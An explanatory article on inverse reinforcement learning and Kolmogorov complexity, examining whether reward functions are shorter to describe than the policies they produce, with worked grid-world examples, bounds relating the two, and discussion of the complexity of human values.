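# Are reward functions simpler than policies, and does simplicity help us infer them?

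## Rewards, policies and the length of a description

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The reward function expresses the agent's goal as a score, and the policy describes its behaviour as an action for every situation. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour commonly assume that the reward function is the more compact of the two, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say it is usually much more succinct. Checking this belief requires exact definitions of both objects and a unit for measuring the length of a description.

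### Environments, rewards, policies and planners

An environment (written M) consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, a starting state and the rules for how actions change the state. This is called a Markov decision process without reward, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the state could be the square it stands on and the actions could be moves in the four compass directions, each of which shifts it by one square unless a shelf is in the way. The rules may involve chance. On a slippery floor, a move might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

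A reward function (written R) gives a number to each pair of a state and an action. Armstrong and Mindermann keep these numbers between −1 and 1. For the warehouse robot, R might give 1 for a move onto the loading dock and 0 for everything else. The goal is to maximize the total reward over time, so twenty moves with no reward are worth making if the next one reaches the dock. Most treatments also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t moves by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, the reward for reaching the dock is worth about 0.82 after 20 moves and about 0.74 after 30, so the shorter route is better.

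A policy (written π) is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, such as "on the square beside the packing table, go east". Teaching material from McGill University (2022) defines a policy more generally, as giving each action a probability. Armstrong and Mindermann use policies that name one action per state, as do the examples below. A policy covers far more than the agent's observed behaviour. The robot may cross only forty squares on its daily round, but its policy has an entry for every square in the building.

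An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward from every starting state. For the robot, that means following a shortest path to the dock from every square. Often, more than one policy is optimal. If the dock lies to the north-east, going north first takes as long as going east first, so the reward function alone does not determine which route the robot takes.

People and many machines do not act optimally, so something has to connect an agent's goals with its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner (written p), a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy, p(R) = π, and that contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A fully rational planner returns an optimal policy. A greedy planner returns a policy that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This works badly with the warehouse reward, because on most squares all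 four moves earn a reward of 0. If the planner breaks ties by going north, the robot drives north until it meets a wall and stays there, unless its path passes right beside the dock. The reward function is the same as before, but the behaviour is quite different. A planner and a reward function proposed together form a planner-reward pair, which is compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

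### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested using it to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Their assumption that the behaviour is optimal matters because it amounts to specifying the planner in advance.

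*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. In imitation learning, one could train a machine to copy the expert's turn at each junction. In inverse reinforcement learning, one infers the reward that best explains the routes, which might put weights on travel time and tolls, and then trains a new policy on that reward. Inferring the reward makes sense when nobody can write it down directly. Good driving, for example, is hard to put into a formula but easy to demonstrate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) mentions ALVINN, a self-driving system from the 1980s whose designers had it mimic human drivers.

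Behaviour never singles out one reward. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless, since it doesn't change which policy is optimal. But a reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this the degeneracy of the problem. They broke the tie by picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the others by the widest margin. Another possible rule is to pick the reward with the shortest description, which requires a definition of "shortest".

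### The shortest program

The standard definition comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity (written K), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs the object and then halts. In symbols, for a fixed programming language U,

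K(x) = min { length of q : U(q) = x },

where q ranges over all programs.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a row of ten thousand 1s as an example of a simple object. A short loop prints it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the row is the number 10,000. The first million digits of pi are also simple, although they look random, because a small program generates them. A record of ten thousand tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no such program, so the best option is to write "print" followed by the whole record.

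A counting argument shows that most strings, like the coin record, are about as complex as they are long. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can have a description more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024.

The definition extends to functions, whose complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the output from the input. K(π) is the length of the shortest program that takes a state and returns the action, and K(R) is the length of the shortest program that takes a state and an action and returns the reward. K(p) is defined the same way for a planner, whose input is a reward function. K depends only on the length of the program, not on how much memory or time it needs to run.

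No program can compute K for every object. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever with no sign that they will never stop. But one can find some program that produces the object, or compress the object with a tool such as gzip, and count the bits. This gives an upper bound on K, and usually nobody can prove that K is not smaller.

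### The constant that depends on the language

The length of a program obviously depends on the language in which the programmer writes it. The founding theorem of the field, the invariance theorem, says how much. Grünwald and Vitányi prove it with a compiler. Let the shortest Java program for some object x be 5,000 bits long, and suppose that a translator from Java, itself written in LISP, takes 100,000 bits (the figures are only for illustration). The translator followed by the Java program is then a LISP description of x, so the shortest LISP description cannot exceed 105,000 bits. The same argument works in the other direction, and so for any two general-purpose languages

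|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x.

Only large differences in complexity are therefore reliable across languages. An object that is 20 bits simpler than another in Java may well be more complex in LISP. But if the gap between two kinds of object keeps growing as the environment gets bigger, it will eventually exceed any constant, and no choice of language can then reverse it. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly consider it not very meaningful to say only that a particular object has complexity b.

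How much this matters in practice depends on the size of C. Kolmogorov, in a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), supposed that estimates from reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique. Armstrong and Mindermann stress instead that nothing in the theorem limits C, and that one can always invent a language in which a favourite hypothesis is written as the single symbol "0" while every competitor needs an enormously long program. There is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable. Arguments from description length have to assume that the language in use is not rigged in this way.

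### Conditional description length

When some information y is already available, the conditional complexity K(x | y) measures how much more is needed to describe x. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. If y is a novel and x is the same novel in capital letters, K(x) is large because a program for x has to produce the entire novel, but K(x | y) is tiny because the program only has to capitalise its input. The invariance theorem also holds for conditional complexity.

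When measuring the description length of a reward or policy, it is natural to take the environment as given. K(R | M) and K(π | M) measure how much information it takes to specify the reward or the policy to someone who already has the states, the actions and the rules, while K(R) and K(π) measure how much it takes for someone who starts with nothing. Grünwald and Vitányi report a result by Péter Gács that connects the two measures. Up to a constant, the length of the shortest joint description of x and y equals K(x) plus the conditional length of y given the shortest program for x. So the shortest joint description of an environment and a reward or policy specifies the environment once, then adds only what the environment does not already contain.

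### Simplicity priors

Description length enters into inference by way of a prior, the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing any data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out the version that goes back to Solomonoff, in which a hypothesis h receives the weight

w(h) = 2^(−K(h)).

Under the simplicity prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable. Hutter presents this rule as a compromise between Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. Every hypothesis with a finite description gets a nonzero probability, and shorter ones get more.

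The weights must add up to at most 1 to serve as probabilities. The convention that no valid program can be the beginning of another guarantees this, because the sum of 2^(−length) over any such set of programs is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality).

Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If two reward functions both predict everything the agent does, this factor is the same for both, so more observations of the same kind leave the ratio of their weights at its prior value. The language-dependent constant also matters more for weights than for lengths, because the weights are exponential in K. A change of language that adds C bits to a description divides its weight by 2^C, which is about 10^30 for C = 100.

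### Two grids

The running example is a pair of small worlds. One, the open grid, has 100 by 100 cells and an agent that can move north, east, south or west. A move off the edge leaves the agent in place. One cell is the goal, and entering it ends the run. The reward function gives 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. Rewards are discounted, so reaching the goal sooner is worth more. An optimal policy takes a shortest route to the goal from every cell.

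Any of 10,000 cells could be the goal, and picking out one of N equally long names takes log₂ N bits, so naming the goal cell takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. The complete reward program also contains an instruction to give a reward of 1 at the named cell and 0 elsewhere. That instruction is the same whichever cell is the goal, so it adds only a fixed number of bits.

A policy written out cell by cell, without compression, is a lookup table. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so 10,000 cells take 20,000 bits. This format can represent all 4^10,000 possible policies on the grid, including those that send the agent round in circles.

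In the walled grid, each cell is independently a wall with probability 0.2, and the goal is an open cell that the agent can reach. Describing this environment requires a map of the walls. At one bit per cell the map would take 10,000 bits, but a good code can use fewer because walls are rarer than open cells. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, a string of n independent draws of this kind has a complexity of about n·H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a single draw. For p = 0.2 the entropy is 0.722 bits, so the wall map has a complexity of about 7,200 bits. Most counts of this sort are only upper bounds, but this one is also a good estimate, since almost no map drawn in this way has a much shorter description.

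| | Open grid | Walled grid |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | a short, fixed program | about 7,200 bits for the wall map |
| Goal cell | about 13.3 bits | about 13.3 bits |
| Lookup table for the policy | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

The bit counts for the walled grid are slightly higher than necessary. About 2,000 cells are walls, where the agent never stands, so someone who already has the map could leave them out. The policy table would then take about 16,000 bits, and naming the goal would take about 13.0 bits.

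Writing the policy as a table takes 20,000 bits, so K(π) is at most 20,000 bits plus the few needed to read the table. A shorter program for the same policy may exist.

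## Why a reward seems simpler than the behaviour it produces

Specifying the goal in the open grid takes about 13 bits, while a lookup table for the policy takes 20,000. People who say that rewards are simpler than policies usually have this kind of contrast in mind, although few of them count bits. The belief is about as old as inverse reinforcement learning, and even early statements of it combine several different claims.

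### Origins of the belief

Kalman posed the problem of recovering an objective from behaviour for control systems in 1964 and solved it for one-dimensional inputs, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Ng and Russell first formulated it for Markov decision processes, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes them as calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If they are right, inferring a reward is worthwhile even though copying the expert's actions would be more direct.

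The slides from McGill University repeat the idea, without the word "robust", as a "presupposition" of learning from an expert in this way. They also describe the reward as "often much more succinct" than the optimal policy, especially in tasks that involve planning. This version allows for exceptions, but the slides give no measurements to support it.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), built a learning method around inferred rewards. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

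R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s).

For a driver, φ₁ might be 1 when the car is on the road and φ₂ might be 1 when it is in reverse. The learner is given the features but not the weights. It starts with some policy and picks weights under which the expert outscores that policy by as much as possible. Then it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies the expert must outscore, and picks weights again. The process, described in slides from the University of Toronto, stops when no reward function scores the expert significantly higher than the policies already found.

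This works without finding the right weights. Let μ(π) be the list of discounted feature totals that a policy π collects on average, so that its expected reward is w·μ(π). If the learner's totals differ from the expert's by at most ε when the differences are added up, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π*)| ≤ ε

for all weights between −1 and 1, where π* is the expert's policy. A learner that spends as much time on the road and in reverse as the expert does will therefore score about as well as the expert, whatever the expert's weights are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing their method with a later proposal, describes the inferred reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the imitations tried so far. The method's success suggests that rewards are useful for finding good policies,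 but it is weak evidence that the reward it finds is the expert's own.

### The drive to the airport

In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn the friend will take, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) quote this passage in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* and comment that "get to the airport" is simpler to describe than how to get there. They suggest that intelligent systems, especially highly competent ones, may have simple objectives and complex ways of achieving them. If so, it may be easier to find a mistake in a learned reward than in the policy trained on it.

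The drive is a good example of a goal that is shorter to describe than the policy. A few words name the destination, but a full policy needs a turn for every junction in the city, including those the friend would reach only by mistake. However, the visitor's prediction also assumes a good deal about the planner, namely that his friend knows the streets and will keep the promise. And he didn't have to infer the goal from the turns, because his friend had offered to take him to the airport. After three turns, a stranger in the back seat might not be able to tell whether the car was heading for the airport or for a hotel on the same road.

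### Length, data and transfer

People who say that rewards are simpler than policies usually mix together three claims: that a reward is shorter to write down than a policy, that a learner needs less data to find it, and that it carries over to new environments. None of these claims implies the others.

The length of a reward function doesn't determine how much data is needed to infer it. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward has an extra penalty of 1 for driving over spilled oil. That clause is short, but a year of demonstrations on a dry floor would reveal nothing about it. For rewards built from features, according to the McGill University slides, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. A single feature can have a long description, so a long reward can require little data. If the only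 unknown is the weight on damaged flooring, the learner has one number to find, even if the feature contains a survey of all 10,000 squares.

Short rewards can also fail to generalise, as an experiment by Michaud and colleagues illustrates. They trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid from an 11-by-11 greyscale image. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The network seemed to have learned a different rule, which was to predict 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. To check this, they tested it on images they had made by hand. With no goal block anywhere, it predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, it predicted a reward close to 0.

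Both rules fit on one line, and in the training environment they almost always agree. But in a hypothetical environment with an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing on the true reward. In a tested environment with two goals, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, partly by luck, even though the learned reward's values were badly off.

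The researchers had similar results with Seaquest, an Atari game, where the learned reward relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. After they removed the score from the screen, the learned reward's predictions became much noisier, yet a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. So looking at a learned reward can show what it responds to, but not whether it will still produce good behaviour. This somewhat weakens the case for checking rewards instead of policies.

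More data from one environment doesn't guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer to another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how behaviour depends on reward, a reward that fits behaviour in one environment may have different optimal policies from the true reward once the transition rules change. This holds even if the new rules are very close to the old ones, and a similar result holds for small changes in the discount factor.

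Reward transfer can work without a guarantee, though. The McGill University slides describe an experiment by Abbeel and colleagues in which a program learned from demonstrations in some parking lots how to weigh lane keeping, reversing, sharp curves and other features. It then used the learned reward to plan a path on the map of a different lot, where a recording of the original steering movements would have been useless. The reward had a better chance of transferring because only the map was new. The car handled as before, and the features still meant the same things.

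A reward can carry over to new situations without being short or easy to learn. A reward that gave the right score in every situation a robot could meet would work everywhere, but it might be very long and take a huge number of demonstrations to learn.

### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One is a lookup table with a move for each position. This is feasible because each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. The other program uses minimax search. It plays out every possible continuation to the end of the game and scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the move that leads to the lowest score, and chooses the move with the highest score.

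Shah points out that the minimax player would still win if the winning conditions changed, whereas the lookup table would not. Suppose completing three in a row now loses the game. The minimax player plays well under the new rule once someone changes the line of code that tests for a winner. The lookup table keeps completing rows and losing, so someone has to write a new one.

Whether the reward carried over is less clear. If the winning rule counts as the reward, then the reward changed and the search procedure stayed the same. If the rule is part of the environment and the reward is "win", the reward stayed the same. Blocking off a square is a cleaner test, because three in a row still wins and the minimax player only has to plan around that square. In each case the player adapts because it has a planner and up-to-date rules as well as a reward.

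The minimax program is also a policy, since it returns a move for every position. The example therefore shows that one way of writing a policy adapts better than another. Comparing a short reward with a lookup table can make policies in general look more complex and fragile than they have to be.

### Objections to the belief

Some policies are shorter than almost any reward. "Always go north" fits on one line however large the grid is. On the open grid, a table with an 8-bit reward for each of the four moves in 10,000 cells takes 320,000 bits, sixteen times as many as the lookup table for a policy. By the counting argument, hardly any of these reward tables can be compressed much, so a reward picked at random from them would almost certainly be longer than a policy picked at random from the lookup tables.

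Defenders of the belief that rewards are simpler than policies can reply that it covers only goal-directed behaviour, such as the planning tasks in the McGill slides. An agent that always goes north is not pursuing a goal in the usual sense, since it does nothing to stop anyone from blocking its way. This reply seems right, but it requires an independent way of telling which agents are goal-directed. If an agent counts as goal-directed because it has a short reward, the belief is true by definition.

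A reward can also contain detail that never affects a choice. Michaud and colleagues mention the standard example, potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose that Φ is 100 in one cell and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. Entering the cell now earns an extra 99. Leaving on the next move costs 100, which is worth 99 after discounting, so the agent has no reason either to seek the cell out or to avoid it. Giving every cell except the goal its own random 8-bit number would add about 80,000 bits to the reward and leave the optimal policy exactly as it was.

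The natural reply is to compare the policy with the shortest reward that produces it. Ng and Russell did something similar. According to The Gradient, they penalised the total size of the rewards, which favours a reward that is zero in all but a few states. Such rewards tend to have short descriptions, but total size doesn't measure description length. A reward of 0.5 in every cell has a large total and a very short description.

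However, the shortest reward that fits may not be the one the agent has, and the difference can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the reward with the 99-point bonus is stored as a table of states and actions. The bonus made no difference to the robot's behaviour in the old warehouse, but then a shelf is put in the special cell. The table still gives the robot 99 points for trying to move into that cell from the neighbouring one. The robot can no longer enter, so it never loses the 100 points for leaving. Since reaching the goal earns only 1 point, the robot will push against the shelf forever.

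The most serious objection is that human values may require a very long description. The complexity of value thesis, also associated with Yudkowsky, holds that people care about many different things and that no short formula captures them all. If so, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell is a poor model of the rewards people most want machines to learn.

A reward can be short and still be hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2017), in their encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that engineers often spend significant effort adjusting a reward until the optimal policy does what they had in mind. Driving well, for example, means balancing speed, following distance, lane preference, the frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb. Once these features are available, five weights at 10 bits each take only 50 bits, and the difficulty is in choosing their values.

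Michaud and colleagues expect human values as a whole to be too complicated to describe by hand. But they argue that the complexity of human objectives should stay constant or grow only slowly, while agents could quickly become more complex as their abilities improve. A reward could then be very long and still be simpler than the policy, by a margin that increases over time. Their experiments don't test this prediction. The prediction is also about how hard a trained agent's workings are to understand, which can increase greatly while the shortest program for the agent's behaviour hardly grows. Such a program can consist of the environment, the reward and an instruction to find the best policy.

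## What the shortest program says about rewards and policies

A program that contains the environment, the reward and an instruction to find the best policy describes the optimal policy, so K(π) is at most the length of that program. Any policy can also be turned into a reward at almost no extra length, which gives a bound in the other direction. Given these two bounds, the belief that rewards are simpler than policies has much less support than the contrast between 13 bits and 20,000 suggests.

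### From a reward to its policy

The program starts with the shortest program for the environment, which takes K(M) bits, and continues with the shortest program for the reward, which takes K(R) bits. No marker has to separate them, because no valid program can be the beginning of another. The last part is a planning routine. For a given state, it works as follows:

1. List every policy that names one action per state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| of them.
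2. Compute the total V(s) that each policy earns on average from each state s. This means solving one equation per state, V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), where P is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all s′.
3. Keep the policies that no other policy beats from any state. In a finite environment there is always at least one.
4. Take the first of these in a fixed order and return its action for the given state.

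If the discount factor counts as part of the environment, this gives

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(M) + c,

where c is the length of the planning routine. The routine is the same for every environment and reward, so c is a constant. On the open grid it would have to go through 4^10,000 policies, which no computer could ever do, but K doesn't charge for running time.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has given two versions of this bound. Her notes on defining goal-directed behaviour use a utility function U and a prior ζ over environments. She points out that "optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, of length K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant. Because ζ is a prior, the bound also covers agents that don't know which environment they are in. She gave the other version in reply to Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who had asked about an Occam's razor for policies.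 In it, an agent samples a hypothesis about the world from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. If simple hypotheses are more probable, the agent will usually sample a simple one, and its policy will then be simple too.

Kosoy adds that the planning doesn't have to be optimal. If a heuristic h replaces the exact search, the bound grows only by the length of h. The greedy planner from the warehouse example takes a few lines of code, so a greedy robot's policy is also at most slightly longer than its reward and environment combined.

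For someone who already has the environment, K(M) drops out and the bound becomes

K(π | M) ≤ K(R | M) + c.

### From a policy to a contrived reward

Any policy π can be turned into a contrived reward, which pays 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 otherwise:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A program for R_π runs the program for π on the state s and checks whether the answer is a. The check takes a fixed number of bits, so

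K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c′.

An agent that follows π receives the maximum reward of 1 on every move. If it takes any other action, it receives 0 on that move and can't make up the loss later. So in every environment, π is the only optimal policy under R_π. A reader of Kosoy's notes described the same construction and remarked that the wrapper around the policy adds only minimal overhead.

The argument assumes that runs don't end early. In the two grids, entering the goal ended the run, so under a contrived reward the agent would avoid the goal to keep collecting reward. So from here on, runs on the grids continue indefinitely. Under the goal reward, the agent still takes a shortest route to the goal, then steps out and back in to earn another reward of 1.

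Let R_min be the shortest reward, given the environment, that yields π. It can't be longer than the contrived reward, and by the first bound it can't be much shorter than the policy. So

| K(π | M) − K(R_min | M) | ≤ C,

where C doesn't depend on the environment, the policy or the reward. Once the environment is given, a policy and the simplest reward that yields it have the same length up to a constant.

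The true reward may not be R_min, because several rewards often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). But if the true reward yields π, it is at least as long as R_min, so it can't be shorter than the policy by more than C. It can be far longer, as with the random bonuses that added 80,000 bits to a reward without changing the optimal policy. Under this measure, given the environment, a reward is never much simpler than its optimal policy and may be much more complex, which is nearly the opposite of the usual belief.

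### Conditions on the result

The environment has to be finite, since otherwise there may be no best policy. If a robot could name any positive whole number n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always earn more, so no choice would be best. In some infinite settings a best policy exists but no program can compute it, so K(π) is undefined.

The planner must also be exact, so that it can distinguish a tie from a tiny difference. It can do this if all rewards and probabilities are fractions. If they are arbitrary real numbers, no program can always decide whether two totals are equal.

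Mistakes in the agent's planning can make the policy much longer to describe. Suppose a robot on the open grid follows the optimal policy except in 500 randomly chosen cells, where it makes a randomly chosen wrong move. Specifying the cells takes about 2,860 bits and specifying the moves about 790, so the policy takes roughly 3,650 more bits. The equality still holds, but R_min is now a reward under which all 500 mistakes are correct, and it is about as long as the flawed policy. Exact planning for the 13-bit goal that the robot was trying to reach no longer produces this policy.

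Ties between equally good moves need a fixed rule, such as preferring north to east, east to south and south to west. On the open grid, two moves are equally good in each of the 9,801 cells, out of 10,000, that share neither a row nor a column with the goal, so there are at least 2^9,801 optimal policies. By the counting argument, almost all of them take about 9,800 bits or more to describe, even though the goal takes only 13. The fixed rule selects an optimal policy with a short description.

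Without such a rule, the equality fails for the all-zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh note that any constant reward has the same effect. If "optimal" only means "tied for best", even a random 20,000-bit lookup table is optimal for the zero reward. The shortest reward for that table would then be a few bits long, and the equality would fail by nearly 20,000 bits. With the fixed rule, the zero reward yields only the policy "always go north", which is about as short as the reward.

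Finally, the policy has to specify one action per state, and the reward has to be able to depend on the action. A policy that chooses randomly between two moves can't be the only optimal one, because if the mixture is optimal, so is each move. In the north-east corner of the open grid, going north and going east both leave the agent where it is, so a reward based only on the agent's location can't make one better than the other, but a contrived reward that depends on the action can.

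Some short instructions can't be expressed exactly as a reward. Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, and its instruction is to take a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, and any reward that makes both ways optimal must make both actions optimal in both states. Taking the same action in both states is then also optimal, even though it violates the instruction.

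### The open grid

On the open grid, the optimal policy with the fixed tie rule is to go north if the goal is further north, otherwise east if it is further east, and otherwise south or west by the same test, in that order. One more line covers what to do on the goal cell. Only the goal's position changes in these instructions from one goal to the next, so the 20,000-bit lookup table shrinks to about 13.3 bits for that position plus a fixed program. The program doesn't have to search, because on an open grid the goal's direction determines the move.

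The contrived reward gets shorter too when written as a program instead of a table. The table needs one bit for each of four moves in 10,000 cells, or 40,000 bits. The program is the policy's program plus the check, so it also takes about 13.3 bits plus a fixed amount.

Even on a grid with a million cells, where naming the goal takes 19.9 bits and the policy's lookup table takes two million, the shortest programs for the policy and the goal reward differ in length only by a constant. The large gap on the open grid came from comparing a compressed reward with an uncompressed policy.

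### The walled grid

The rule for the open grid fails on the walled grid, where the robot sometimes has to go around an obstacle or back out of a dead end. A program given the wall map can still run the planning routine, so the policy again takes about 13.3 bits plus a constant. Without the map as input, the program has to include it, and the policy can then take up to about 7,200 bits more than the reward.

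| | Open grid | Walled grid |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Policy as a lookup table | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Policy as a program, environment given | about 13.3 bits | about 13.3 bits |
| Policy as a program, environment not given | about 13.3 bits | at most about 7,200 bits |

The figures for programs leave out the fixed parts, such as the planning routine.

The entries for wall cells, where the robot never stands, partly determine how close the policy comes to 7,200 bits. If these entries are blank, they reproduce the whole map. If they are all "north", the policy reveals less of the map, but still a good deal. For instance, if the robot goes east when the goal is directly north, something must be blocking the way.

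So everything in the policy beyond the goal is information about the environment. Unlike the constant, this gap grows with the grid. With a million cells, the wall map takes about 722,000 bits, while the goal still takes about 20. In that sense, the reward is simpler here. But a robot with only the reward can't find its way to the goal. It also needs the map, either in memory or through its sensors, and the map contains the information the policy would otherwise have provided.

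### How much a policy reveals about its environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment in a more general setting. The environment has n states and m actions. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. An observer starts with a uniform distribution over the possible transition probabilities, then learns which policy is optimal.

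Their theorem shows that learning the optimal policy yields exactly n log₂ m bits of information, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies, so learning the optimal one yields 3 bits. The result holds for discounted rewards, long-run averages, and totals over a fixed number of steps, with a minor condition when there is only one step.

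The proof divides the space of environments according to which policy is optimal. If two policies differ in a single state and the first is optimal, swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in that state makes the second optimal instead. Since a swap doesn't change volumes, every policy is optimal in an equal share of the space. Harwood and colleagues also prove that ties occur only in a set of environments with zero volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the space to one of mⁿ equal parts, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

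For 10,000 states and four moves this comes to 20,000 bits, exactly the length of the lookup table. All the policies are equally likely in this setting, so by the counting argument almost none of them has a description much shorter than its table. But the reward can be as simple as a higher number in one state than in all the others, which takes only a handful of bits. In this most extreme version of the walled grid, nearly all of the policy's 20,000 bits are about the environment, which has some 400 million transition probabilities.

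The theorem doesn't apply directly to either grid. In a grid, most transitions have a probability of zero, since no single move takes the robot from one corner to the other, and the set of environments with even one such zero has zero volume. Actions also have no consistent meaning in the theorem's typical environment. An observer who sees what "north" does in one state can't predict what it does in another, so there are no regularities for a short program to exploit. An extension of the theorem replaces the uniform distribution with any other that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but grids fail that condition too. For other distributions, n log₂ m is only a maximum. On the walled grid, the policy can't reveal more than the 7,200 bits the map contains.

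The theorem uses Shannon information, which is an average over randomly drawn environments, whereas K measures individual objects. Harwood and colleagues leave a version of the theorem for description length to future work.

### The complexity of a single route

A complete policy specifies actions even for states the agent never visits. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) defines execution complexity as the description length of just the action sequence that a policy produces from a given starting state, in a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps.

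The two measures can differ greatly. If a robot crosses the walled grid in 200 moves, the sequence takes at most about 400 bits, while the full policy may take thousands. If the robot starts right next to the goal, its first trip is a single move, which takes 2 bits, fewer than it takes to name the goal. An observer sees only routes like these, not the full policy.

Stefansson and Johansson use their measure to choose among optimal policies. They tested the method on a robot crossing an empty square room from one corner to the opposite one. In the largest room, 60 cells on a side, they put the number of optimal routes at around 10^36, so picking one out by number would take about 120 bits. They computed all the optimal moves, then searched among them for routes with a short description, using an estimate of K because K is uncomputable. The simplest routes they found in this room had an estimated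 complexity of 58.80. Many routes in the three rooms they tried consisted of long runs of the same move or regular alternation between right and down. In the smallest room, one of the lowest-scoring routes went right to the corner and then down. A fixed rule of preferring right to down would produce the same route without any search for simplicity.

The estimates are rough. Most routes found in the 20-by-20 room scored below 40, although the best score in the 10-by-10 room was 47.30 and the routes there were only half as long. Stefansson and Johansson acknowledge that some of the patterns may come from the estimation method.

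They also prove that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can't find the best trade-off between reward and complexity. The complexity of a sequence isn't the sum of a value for each move, since one more move can complete a pattern and make the whole sequence simpler. Their second algorithm therefore limits the complexity of each block of twelve moves. Under the strictest limit, the robot could only repeat a single action throughout a block. When the goal was in the middle of the room, the reward was as simple as before, but this simplest behaviour never reached the goal from some starting cells.

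### Complex values and simple outcomes

The result of an agent's behaviour can be simpler than both its policy and its values. The cryptographer Wei Dai made this point in an essay about the complexity-of-value thesis. He accepts the thesis but denies that complex values must produce a complex future.

Dai gives the example of an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium" that matters to it far more than all the rest. As long as the alien has no means of doing this, it behaves much like anyone else. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up rather simple, although the alien's values are at least as complex as a human's. Dai thinks something similar could be true of people, because the resources of a galaxy would easily satisfy most human desires, with perhaps only a few exceptions. He leaves the question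 open, and warns that underestimating the complexity of human values is arguably the greater danger.

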